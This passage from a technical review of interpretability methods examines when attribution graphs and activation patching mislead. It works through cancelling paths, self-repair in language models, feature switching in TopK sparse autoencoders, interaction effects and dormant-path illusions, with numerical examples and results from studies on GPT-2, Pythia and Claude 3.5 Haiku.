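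If s and u vary independently, then s and t are independent. The graph does not imply this, because it has an arrow from s to t and a path through m. The independence holds only because 0.6 and −0.6 cancel exactly.

The PC algorithm, a simpler relative of FCI that assumes no latent confounders, would draw the wrong graph from records of s, m and t. It removes the link between s and t because they are independent, and it keeps the links between m and each of them. Since s and t become dependent once m is held fixed, the algorithm treats m as their common effect and draws an arrow from t to m. The records fit this graph perfectly, because m = t − 0.6 × s is the original equation rearranged.

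Ablating s also fails to reveal its influence on t. On a prompt where s is 1 and u is 1.6, m is 1 and t is 1.6. Setting s to 0 raises m to 1.6 but leaves t unchanged. t falls to 1 only if the researcher also holds m at 1.

An attribution graph shows both routes, because its edges come from weights and activations on the prompt and not from correlations or total effects:

| Source | To m | To t |
|---|---|---|
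| u | 1.6 | |
| s | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| m | | 1 |
| Sum of edges | 1 | 1.6 |

The influence scores used for pruning are less reliable here because they ignore signs. The direct edge from s supplies 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 0.375 of the input to t. The path through m adds (0.6 ÷ 2.2) × (1 ÷ 1.6) = 0.17, so the influence of s is 0.55. The influence of u is only 0.45, although u alone determines t.

Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero before calculating influence. This puts u ahead, 0.625 to 0.375, but it discards the edge from s to m, so the scores reflect only s's positive effect on t.

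Cancellation can also happen inside a single edge, because a CLT feature's edge combines its writes to several layers. If the CLT has no feature for m and has merged that step into s, the writes of s contribute both 0.6 and −0.6 to the same edge. The edge is then zero, so pruning removes it. Supernodes can hide opposing routes in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues generally try to group features whose effects on later nodes have the same sign.

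### How near-cancellation becomes common

Coefficients that cancel exactly have measure zero, which is the usual defence of causal faithfulness. But with a limited number of observations, a tiny correlation looks the same as none. *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) therefore studies a stricter condition, strong faithfulness, which requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero to be larger than some value λ in absolute value. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables when some of the others are held fixed.

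Their smallest example has the same shape as the graph of s, m and t. Let X₁ affect X₂ with coefficient a and X₃ with coefficient b, and let X₂ affect X₃ with coefficient c. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is b + ac, which is 0.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 0 for s and t. The partial correlation of X₁ and X₂ given X₃ is also zero when a = bc. Holding a common effect fixed creates an association between its causes, and this association can offset the direct effect of X₁ on X₂.

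Each of these equations describes a surface in the space of coefficients. The surfaces have no volume, but the regions close to them do, and larger graphs have more surfaces with more complicated shapes. Uhler and colleagues proved lower bounds on the share of coefficient settings that fall in these regions when each coefficient is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For ten variables and λ = 0.01, their formulas give:

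| Shape of the graph | Formula | Share that violates strong faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, with one route between any two variables | 1 − 0.99⁹ | At least 9% |
| One loop, ignoring the direction of the arrows | 1 − 0.99⁴⁶ | At least 37% |
| One cause, one effect and eight parallel mediators | 1 − 0.99¹⁰³² | At least 99.99% |

They also simulated random graphs of ten variables in which each variable had two neighbours on average. About 70 per cent of these graphs violated the condition at λ = 0.001, and about 90 per cent at λ = 0.01. Requiring every coefficient to be large reduced violations considerably for trees but made almost no difference for parallel mediators, because strong effects can cancel as easily as weak ones when there are many routes.

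Attribution graphs often have many parallel routes from a token to the output, so they resemble the worst case more than the tree. The percentages do not apply to attribution graphs, however, because trained weights are not uniform random draws and features have thresholds.

Uhler and colleagues point out that near-cancellation is no longer a problem when the order of the variables is known, because a researcher can then test each direct effect while holding the other earlier variables fixed. Attribution graphs have this advantage because a transformer's layers and token positions supply the order. Near-cancellation is therefore mainly a problem for experiments that record only total effects.

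### When one activation determines another

Holding earlier variables fixed does not work with observational records if one variable exactly determines another, and such exact dependence is also a problem for FCI. If s is either 0 or 1, m copies s, and t copies m, then knowing either s or m means the other adds no information about t. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would remove both links to t and leave it isolated, although t depends on both variables. No causal graph implies exactly this set of independences.

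*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post on choosing between candidate circuits, applies this point to neural networks. Every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below, so the post concludes that no causal graph over the activations is faithful. It suggests using Garrabrant and colleagues' factored space models instead. These models define independence by the separate underlying factors each variable depends on, so they can handle variables that determine one another.

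Features in a dictionary determine one another less completely than neurons do, because missing features and reconstruction errors leave some variation that the recorded features do not determine. A researcher can test more directly whether t follows m or s by intervening to set m to 1 while s stays at 0, a combination that never occurs in ordinary text.

### Why cancellation may not be a coincidence

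The measure-zero argument assumes that neither nature nor training is especially likely to produce coefficients that cancel. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* compares these coefficients to rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers but come up constantly because people do not pick numbers at random from the number line.

Its main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity varies widely. Their muscle cells have two ion pumps that together keep the balance of ions steady. External salinity affects the cells in several ways, yet internal and external salinity are independent over the range in which the slugs live. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have been less likely to survive and reproduce, so evolution favoured coefficients that cancel.

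Weinberger (2023) argues in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* that self-regulating systems can violate faithfulness even without cancelling paths, and that such cases should be widespread. Boone (2019) reaches a similar conclusion in *Functional Robustness* about systems that keep working when their parts change, including neural systems.

Training can favour cancellation too. In the example of s, m and t, suppose the direct weight from s to t is w instead of 0.6. Then t = u + (w − 0.6) × s, and the error in t is (w − 0.6) × s. Training that reduces the squared error will push w towards 0.6, where the two routes cancel exactly. Networks that store features in overlapping directions have many opportunities to learn such corrections, but how often they do is an empirical question.

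### Backup heads and self-repair

Language models can also compensate when a researcher removes one of their parts, as the attention heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiments seemed to do. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described an early case in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). When the model has to name the person who receives an object, certain attention heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little, which they called backup heads, took over much of the copying.

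McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated an entire attention layer and found that later layers compensated. They did so even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and would encourage a network to learn backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete, varied from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overcorrected.

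An activation threshold is enough to make one feature a backup for another. Suppose feature a has an activation of 2 and adds 2 to a logit. A backup feature, b, has a preactivation of 1.6 − a, which is −0.4, so it is inactive. When a researcher removes a, the activation of b rises to 1.6 and adds 1.6 to the logit, so the logit falls only from 2 to 1.6. The attribution graph has an edge of 2 from a to the logit and no node for b. It correctly describes what produced the logit on this run, but a researcher who used it to predict the effect of removing a would expect a drop of 2, five times the actual drop of 0.4. Removing both features lowers the logit by 2, even though removing b alone has no effect.

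Some compensation happens without a backup component. Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to the final normalisation of the residual stream. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), its size is 5, and a logit is the sum of the two normalised coordinates, or 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4. Removing the part that wrote the 3 leaves (0, 4), whose size is 4, so the logit becomes 4 ÷ 4 = 1. A local replacement model freezes the denominator at 5, so it would predict 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The normalisation therefore offsets a third of the predicted fall from 1.4 to 0.8.

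### Features that other features suppress

Backup features are inactive until something goes wrong, but a feature's inactivity can also be part of the normal mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku while studying hallucinations. Features for familiar people or for questions with known answers suppress the model's "can't answer" features. Explaining a hallucination therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" features stayed off.

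Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 3 from the general form of a question and has a threshold of 0. A famous name contributes −4, so the preactivation is −1 and the model answers. An unknown name contributes nothing, so the preactivation stays at 3 and the model declines. A vaguely familiar name contributes −3.2, so the preactivation is −0.2 and the model answers even though it has no relevant facts. An attribution graph for this invented answer would show the features that promoted it but not the "can't answer" feature, which was just below its threshold.

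A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. Finding the feature is harder, because a dictionary for a large model has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active on at least one of the two. They also suggest searching for features that a single ablation would switch on.

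Combining evidence from many prompts doesn't remove the difficulty. With millions of features, many virtual weights connect features that are never active together, so these weights have no effect in practice. Researchers can filter them out by counting how often two features are active on the same token. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and the filter wrongly removes the connection between them.

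### Predicting which features will switch

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often an intervention switches features on or off and tested a way to predict which ones. The experiments used pairs of SAEs on the residual stream at adjacent layers. Most were TopK SAEs, which keep the k features with the largest positive preactivations. A feature's margin is how far its preactivation would have to move, with the others unchanged, for the feature to enter or leave that set.

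In a small example, a TopK SAE keeps two of three features. An intervention at the earlier layer lowers the preactivation of feature B by 0.2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preactivation before | 5 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Preactivation after | 5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Activation before | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Activation after | 5 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Prediction that keeps the original features | 5 | 2.8 | 0 |

B had a margin of only 0.1, so C replaces it. A standard attribution graph predicts only that B changes by −0.2. Li scores a prediction by dividing the size of its error by the size of the true change in activations, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a prediction of no change scores 1. The standard graph scores 0.97.

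Li's alternative, the margin graph, uses the same derivatives but applies them to every feature at the next layer, including the inactive ones. It adds the predicted changes to all the preactivations and then selects the top k again. In the example, it correctly predicts that C replaces B. It is exact whenever the part of the model between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention.

On five public pairs of TopK SAEs for models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, setting one active feature to zero changed which features the next layer selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted on average for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in activations. A milder intervention, reducing a feature's activation by a tenth, changed the selection in 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

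The table gives the median errors after setting one feature to zero. The last row is a pair of ReLU SAEs.

| SAE pair | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
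| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

Including the inactive features helps little unless the active features are also selected again. When Li predicted every feature's preactivation but applied the old cutoff, the median error on the first pair was 0.516 across three intervention strengths, close to the standard graph's 0.564. Selecting the active features again reduced it to 0.033. The cutoff matters because the features compete for a fixed number of places, so C can become active when B falls, even if C's preactivation hasn't changed.

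This competition also affects the search for features that a single ablation would activate. Li tested several methods of predicting which features would become active, given how many would. On the first pair, choosing the features closest to the cutoff was right 43 per cent of the time, and choosing those with the largest predicted increase was right less than 3 per cent. Combining the two, as the margin graph does, was right 85 per cent of the time.

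The advantage shrinks for larger interventions because the linear prediction of the preactivations becomes less accurate. When Li set all 16 active features to zero on the first pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, compared with 0.631 for the standard graph. The margin graph is also slower than experiments at the usual scale. For 48 interventions at one position, it took 10.3 milliseconds on an A100 processor, while rerunning that part of the model took 2.9 milliseconds and gave exact answers.

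### Smooth and abrupt thresholds

Switching also occurs in ReLU SAEs, where setting one feature to zero moved at least one feature across the threshold in 69 per cent of cases. But a ReLU feature grows gradually from zero as its preactivation rises, so the features that crossed accounted for only 5 per cent of the squared change. In a TopK SAE, a feature that enters the top k jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff. The public ReLU and TopK SAEs also differ in training data and software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the selection rule, but the size of the difference is consistent with the mathematics.

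The JumpReLU features in Anthropic's CLTs resemble both designs. Each has its own threshold, so one feature's activation does not force another to zero. But a feature that crosses its threshold jumps from zero to the threshold value, as in a TopK SAE. Li shows how to calculate margins for JumpReLU but did not test a JumpReLU dictionary. How often these jumps disrupt an attribution graph probably depends on how high the thresholds are and how many features are close to them.

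### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

One would expect a more accurate account of the features to predict the model's output better. Li tested this on sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject, using the first SAE pair. The measure was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. For each intervention, Li inserted the predicted activations at the next layer, kept the SAE's original reconstruction error, and compared the resulting change in this difference with the true change. Over 4,893 interventions with an appreciable effect, the average errors were:

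| Activations inserted at the next layer | Average error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| Standard graph's prediction plus randomly chosen new features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| True activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

Even predictions from the true activations were worse than predicting no change, so the margin graph's mistakes about features cannot be the main reason for its poor result. The problem is that the reconstruction error changes when features switch.

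In the example with A, B and C, suppose the directions are perpendicular and the model's activation is 5A + 3B + 2.9C. The SAE reconstructs 5A + 3B and leaves 2.9C as the error. After the intervention, the true activation is 5A + 2.8B + 2.9C, and the SAE reconstructs 5A + 2.9C and leaves 2.8B as the error. Combining the new features with the old error gives 5A + 5.8C, which counts C twice and leaves out B. The standard graph keeps both the old features and the old error, so it correctly gives 5A + 2.8B + 2.9C.

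On the public TopK pairs, the combined change from features that switched on or off was, at the median, 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the model's activation. The change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Much of the switching therefore reflects how the SAE divides an activation between its features and its error, and the activation itself may have changed very little.

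Local replacement models also hold their errors constant, so they could count the same contribution twice. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and a preactivation of 0.9, and the error node supplies the 0.9 that the feature does not write. If an intervention raises the preactivation to 1.1, the feature writes 1.1 while the error node still supplies 0.9, for a total of 2 instead of the true value of 1.1.

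The problem grows when a prediction passes through several layers of features. Li predicted activations two layers ahead by first predicting the intermediate features, then using their output as input to the next step. The median error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Passing the change through both layers of the model without converting it into features reduced the error to 0.053. The intermediate features omitted the change in the reconstruction error, which is also part of the next layer's input. A path through several nodes of an attribution graph may lose information at each step for the same reason. However, these experiments used SAEs on the residual stream, whereas transcoders leave the stream itself in place.

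### Graphs from different seeds

Features close to the cutoff also help explain why dictionaries trained with different seeds give different graphs. Li trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with six seeds and tested whether the edges in one seed's graph could be calculated from those in another's. For example, if a feature in one dictionary is the sum of two features in the other, its edges should be the sums of their edges. Li therefore approximated each encoder and decoder vector in one dictionary with a combination of up to 32 vectors from the other.

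These combinations reproduced 57 per cent of the graph, measured by the squared size of its edges, when they used all the features in both dictionaries. Matching features one to one reproduced only 22 per cent. An attribution graph shows only the edges between features that were active on the prompt. The combinations reproduced 85 per cent of these edges when they used every feature in the other dictionary, but 47 per cent when they used only its active features.

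Most of the loss came from features that narrowly missed being active. When Li added back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff, this recovered 73 per cent of the loss, compared with 11 per cent for a random tenth. Two seeds can therefore share most of the effects that matter for a prompt but produce different graphs, because different features happen to fall just above the cutoff.

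A researcher comparing graphs from two seeds should include the features just below the cutoff before concluding that the graphs describe different mechanisms. This will not usually make individual nodes match, since a single vector from the other dictionary approximated only 20 per cent of the decoder vectors well.

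## What interventions on features can establish

Two dictionaries can give different graphs for the same prompt, but each graph implies predictions that researchers can test on the underlying model. If a graph has a path from feature A through feature B to a logit, then weakening A should weaken B and change the logit. To test this, researchers weaken A, rerun the model, and measure B and the logit.

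### Changing a feature in the underlying model

The underlying model contains activations but no features, so researchers intervene on a feature by changing its contribution to the MLP output. If a feature has an activation of 4 and a decoder vector d, setting the activation to zero means subtracting 4d from the MLP output. Multiplying the activation by −1, as Ameisen and colleagues did in their acronym experiments, means subtracting 8d. To swap two features, researchers subtract the first one's contribution and add the second one's, using an activation recorded on another prompt.

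Intervening on CLT features takes more care because they write to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and part of layer 3's real output is a response to layer 2. A researcher who changes layer 2, lets layer 3 respond, and also adds the feature's write to layer 3 counts that part twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them at those values, and let only the MLPs after that range respond.

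Under this set-up, some predictions are almost certain to hold. Suppose A has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to B, and B has a virtual weight of 1.5 to the logit. With the attention patterns and intermediate MLP outputs held fixed, removing A must lower B's preactivation by 2, because that is how the edge was calculated. Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe direct edges as "nearly forced to be confirmed". The resulting drop of 3 in the logit is less certain, because it requires the real MLP to respond to the change in its input by writing 2 units less of B's decoder vector.

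*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports a test of direct edges. The edge weights are first-order approximations, so the measured effects could have differed from them. The test added a unit vector along a source feature's decoder direction throughout one turn of a conversation and measured the change in the target's preactivation. Across 300 conversations, the measured changes agreed substantially with the edge weights. But the test covered only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, so it could not detect effects that the graphs had missed.

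### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph has paths of both kinds. Along the longer path, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin" features. A shorter path leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

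Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer path by inhibiting one group of features at a time. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

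They then swapped the intermediate step from Texas to California. They found California features in the graph for the same question about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with other places, some of which were not US states, and these needed stronger injections.

This result shows that the Texas features influence the answer. General damage to the model can't explain the result, because damage might stop the model from saying "Austin" but would not favour the capital of California in particular.

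The swap does not show how much of the original answer came through Texas. Suppose the Texas path adds 2 to the logit for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 3. Multiplying the Texas features by −1 changes their contribution from 2 to −2, which leaves "Austin" with 1. If the California features add 2 to "Sacramento", the answer changes, even though the shortcut supplied most of the original logit. Setting the Texas features to zero instead would leave "Austin" with 3, so the answer would not change. Whether a swap succeeds therefore depends on the strength of the intervention as well as on the mechanism.

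It is also unclear what the swapped features represent. They might identify the state, with later layers looking up its capital, or they might carry a set of associations that already includes Sacramento. Asking for another fact about the state, such as its largest city, would help distinguish these accounts. If the features identify the state, the same swap should make the model answer Los Angeles.

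Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which removes one way of fitting the explanation to the results. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from the successes. The Dallas experiment is good evidence that a two-step path operates on this prompt, but it doesn't show how often graphs are right.

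### How often the predictions hold

Ameisen and colleagues looked for a more general answer by removing every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recording the activations of later features. They applied each change over three layers, starting at the one where the feature takes its input. The influence of one feature on another, calculated from the graph, had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical). Few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect. Influence also predicted the effect of a removal on the model's output better than direct edges or activation strength did.

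The correlation does not test whether the graph gets the sign of each effect right. Influence has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues took the absolute value of each measured effect. A graph in which A excites B would score equally well if A really inhibited B. Some of the agreement also comes from the set-up, which guarantees direct effects on targets that read within the three patched layers.

A second test compared the whole local replacement model with the underlying model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and measured how the activations changed at later layers. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, even a predicted change of the best possible length has a squared error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the true change's squared size. Most of the error at this distance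 therefore seems to come from the predicted change's direction, not its size.

The errors compound over further layers. The predicted directions worsen gradually, while the predicted sizes can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. PLTs gave broadly similar results, with a smaller error after one layer, but the largest PLT's errors built up slightly faster after several layers.

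These measurements look worse than the case studies, partly because the case studies use less demanding tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb a whole supernode and check whether the activity of other supernodes rises or falls. They also try several end layers for the intervention and report the one with the largest effect, which gives each experiment several chances to succeed. The effect also depends on the intervention's strength. In the acronym graph, inhibiting "say _A" (a feature that promotes an A in the second position) had only a minor effect at a factor of −1 but a clear one at −5.

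In an addition experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change but not what it would become. The graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 suppressed the first path and left the others mostly intact, as the graph predicts. The answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had computed the final digit by adding 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

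### A test on image models

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied attribution graphs to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in four steps. The model processes the text and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. For each of 86 graphs, they removed the 30 features with the most influence on other features, one at a time, from the original model and measured the effect on the other 29, which gave 870 ordered pairs per graph. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let the attention patterns change in response to each removal.

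The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain a feature in the image stream and 0.55 for those that explain one in the text stream. Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Two other image models had averages of 0.62 and 0.58. Results close to 0.72 from a different kind of model are encouraging, although these comparisons also ignore signs. The graphs predicted the strongest effects best. Among pairs with similar predicted influence, the actual effects could differ by a factor of ten or more.

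Mazur and colleagues also tested whether graphs help to choose features for steering. Given a prompt such as "a white stop sign", the model often draws a red one. They suppressed a feature for red together with three companions, and varied how they chose the companions:

| Choice of companions | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
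| Three features often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Three features from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant, so a method that uses no causal information steers the colour almost as well. Successful steering alone is therefore weak evidence that a graph's edges are right. Steering with the graph's features destroyed the object less often, which is better evidence for the graph.

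### What patching one site cannot reveal

Most intervention studies change one component at a time. In activation patching, a researcher replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt and measures the change in the model's output. Researchers often use these individually measured effects to describe a whole circuit, which assumes that one component's effect would stay the same if another component changed.

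Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why single-site patching may be unable to test this assumption. Suppose A feeds B through a linear link

b = ma + c

and a is normally a₀. Patching A lets B recompute, so b − ma − c stays at zero. Patching B leaves A alone, so a − a₀ stays at zero. The product

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is therefore zero in every state that the experiments reach, and a researcher can add any multiple of it to an explanation without changing the fit.

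Suppose b = 2a and a₀ = 1, so that b is normally 2. One explanation is that the output is a + b, and a rival explanation is that it is a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a).

| Experiment | a | b | First explanation | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A, hold B at its normal value | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

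Changing b from 2 to 5 when a is 1 raises the output by 3 under both explanations, so this comparison can't distinguish them. When a is 3, the same change raises the output by 3 under the first explanation but by 9 under the rival.

The experiments leave more of the formula undetermined as the number of sites grows. A cubic formula in a and b has ten coefficients. Along each line of patched states, the output is a cubic in one variable, with four coefficients. The two lines share the unpatched state, so the experiments fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent combinations of the ten coefficients and leave three, or 30 per cent, undetermined. With five sites, they fix 16 of 56 and leave 71.4 per cent undetermined.

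These results hold exactly only for ideal linear links. If A reaches B through a normalisation step, only terms of degree five or higher can go undetected, and no polynomial term can if the link is a softmax. Kadu and colleagues also examined 185 runs of three language models, in which the patched states scattered around a line instead of lying exactly on it. In these runs, single-site patching could in principle distinguish all the cubic formulas, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 runs, the term predicted from the link had a mean-square effect over ten times larger when they patched both sites. They chose this analysis after inspecting the data.

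The missing experiments provide a direct test. Let Y(u, v) be the output when A is set to u and B to v, and let 0 stand for a component's normal output. The contrast

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

is zero if B's effect carries over from the normal state of A to the changed one. In the table, it is 8 − 5 − 6 + 3 = 0 for the first explanation and 6 + 3 − 6 + 3 = 6 for the rival.

Kadu and colleagues applied this test to GPT-2 small on the task of naming the person who receives an object. They changed heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and measured whether this altered the effect of the heads that copy the right name to the output. In a typical run, the copying head's effect changed by only 2.62 per cent of its usual size (root mean square over the tested states) and by 17.4 per cent at most. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria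 for a small change in all eight sentence templates. Its comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too small to distinguish from numerical noise.

The effect therefore carried over well in this case, but the single-site results could not have established that. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to those results and used it to predict the contrasts, with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero. Their test also forced the copying head's output to chosen values, so it doesn't cover how the first heads change what the second ones copy.

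When an attribution graph claims that features act together, researchers should test the claim by intervening on those features together. *DifFRACT* reports that suppressing the dog features on a prompt for a dog produced a cat in one of 36 images, and that inverting a feature that suppresses cat features produced none. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1 per cent of images, but the intervention strengths also differed between the experiments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining the interventions.

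### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

Even the effect of patching a single component may not be due to that component alone. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure this effect. A researcher can run the model on the original prompt and give the component its value from an altered prompt, or run the model on the altered prompt and restore the component's original value. The two results differ by an interaction, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model.

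Suppose a component M and the rest of the model each supply a signal on the original prompt and neither does on the altered one. The output is 1 or 0, depending on a rule:

| Rule | Effect of removing M's signal | Effect of restoring M's signal | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal is enough | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 |
| Both signals are needed | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |

M looks useless when it is removed under the first rule or restored under the second. Both measurements are valid, but removal tests whether M is necessary, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient.

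In GPT-2 small, restoring the main head that copies the correct name has an effect of 2.575 logits, while removing it has an effect of only 0.294, an interaction of −2.281. Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring them alone has almost no effect, because the heads that use their signal lack their other inputs.

The size of the interaction depends on the prompts. When the altered prompt only swapped the names, the two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 small similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.919. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and was 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction is bounded by the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves, how far the rest of the stream moves, and how sharply the later layers curve between the two.

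Groups of components interact as well. Ablating the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise that lead when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is ablated. An experiment on a supernode also measures the combined effect of its members, so a researcher needs further tests to divide that effect among them.

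Interactions are rare in models that researchers compile from short programs to serve as test cases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that 99 of 129 such models had essentially none, because those models store each variable in a separate subspace. A method that works on them may therefore fail on trained networks.

Curvature in later layers also causes errors when researchers estimate effects from a single gradient calculation, as many do because running a separate experiment for every component takes a lot of compute. If the output is a² and a rises from 1 to 2, the true change is 3, but the gradient at the start predicts 2. Adding half the second derivative times the squared change supplies the missing 1. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in language models comes from the response of the later network and not from curvature at the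 patched component. The two kinds of curvature differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Their correction for the network's curvature, applied in five steps, reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. It corrects each component separately and omits the terms that arise when several change at once.

### Dormant paths

An intervention can also change the output through a dormant path, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 for methods that patch a single direction of an activation. The direction may combine a part that varies with the property of interest but has no effect and a part that affects the output but does not normally vary with the property.

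Suppose a layer has two coordinates, u and v. The coordinate u is 1 when a sentence's subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read v, but v is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The model actually chooses its verb using information from another layer. A researcher now patches the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), from a plural sentence into a singular one:

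| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Plural sentence | 1 | 0 |
| Singular sentence | −1 | 0 |
| Singular sentence after the patch | 0 | 1 |

The patch changes v from 0 to 1. If a positive v favours plural verbs, the output shifts towards plural verbs, just as it would if the researcher had found where the model stores the subject's number. Patching u and v separately exposes the problem. Patching u alone would have no effect, and patching v alone would have none either, since v is the same in both sentences.

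Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive explanations, and that the cases Makelov and colleagues found in practice were artefacts of how they trained and evaluated their interventions. Whether a patch meets the definition can depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose again that a layer outputs a + b, and that b always equals −a on ordinary prompts. Patching a from another prompt is a straightforward test of one neuron. But if we describe the layer by the sum and difference of a and b, the same patch changes both the difference, which varies without affecting the output, and the sum, which affects the output but never varies on ordinary prompts. The patch would then count as an illusion, although a is one of the two inputs to the output.

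Even so, the example with u and v is a serious problem for a claim about mechanism, because the researcher would name the wrong layer. Transcoder features have decoder vectors trained to reproduce ordinary MLP outputs, so they are less exposed to this problem than directions found by searching for the largest effect on the output. But an incorrect part of a decoder vector that adds little reconstruction error could still matter when a researcher multiplies the feature by a large factor.

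### Activations the model never produces

Strong interventions are common. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's output, and when they added features from another prompt, they often used activations well above the usual level. Mazur and colleagues used factors as extreme as −80. Transcoder features are never negative in ordinary use, so a negative factor makes a feature produce an output it would never produce on a real prompt.

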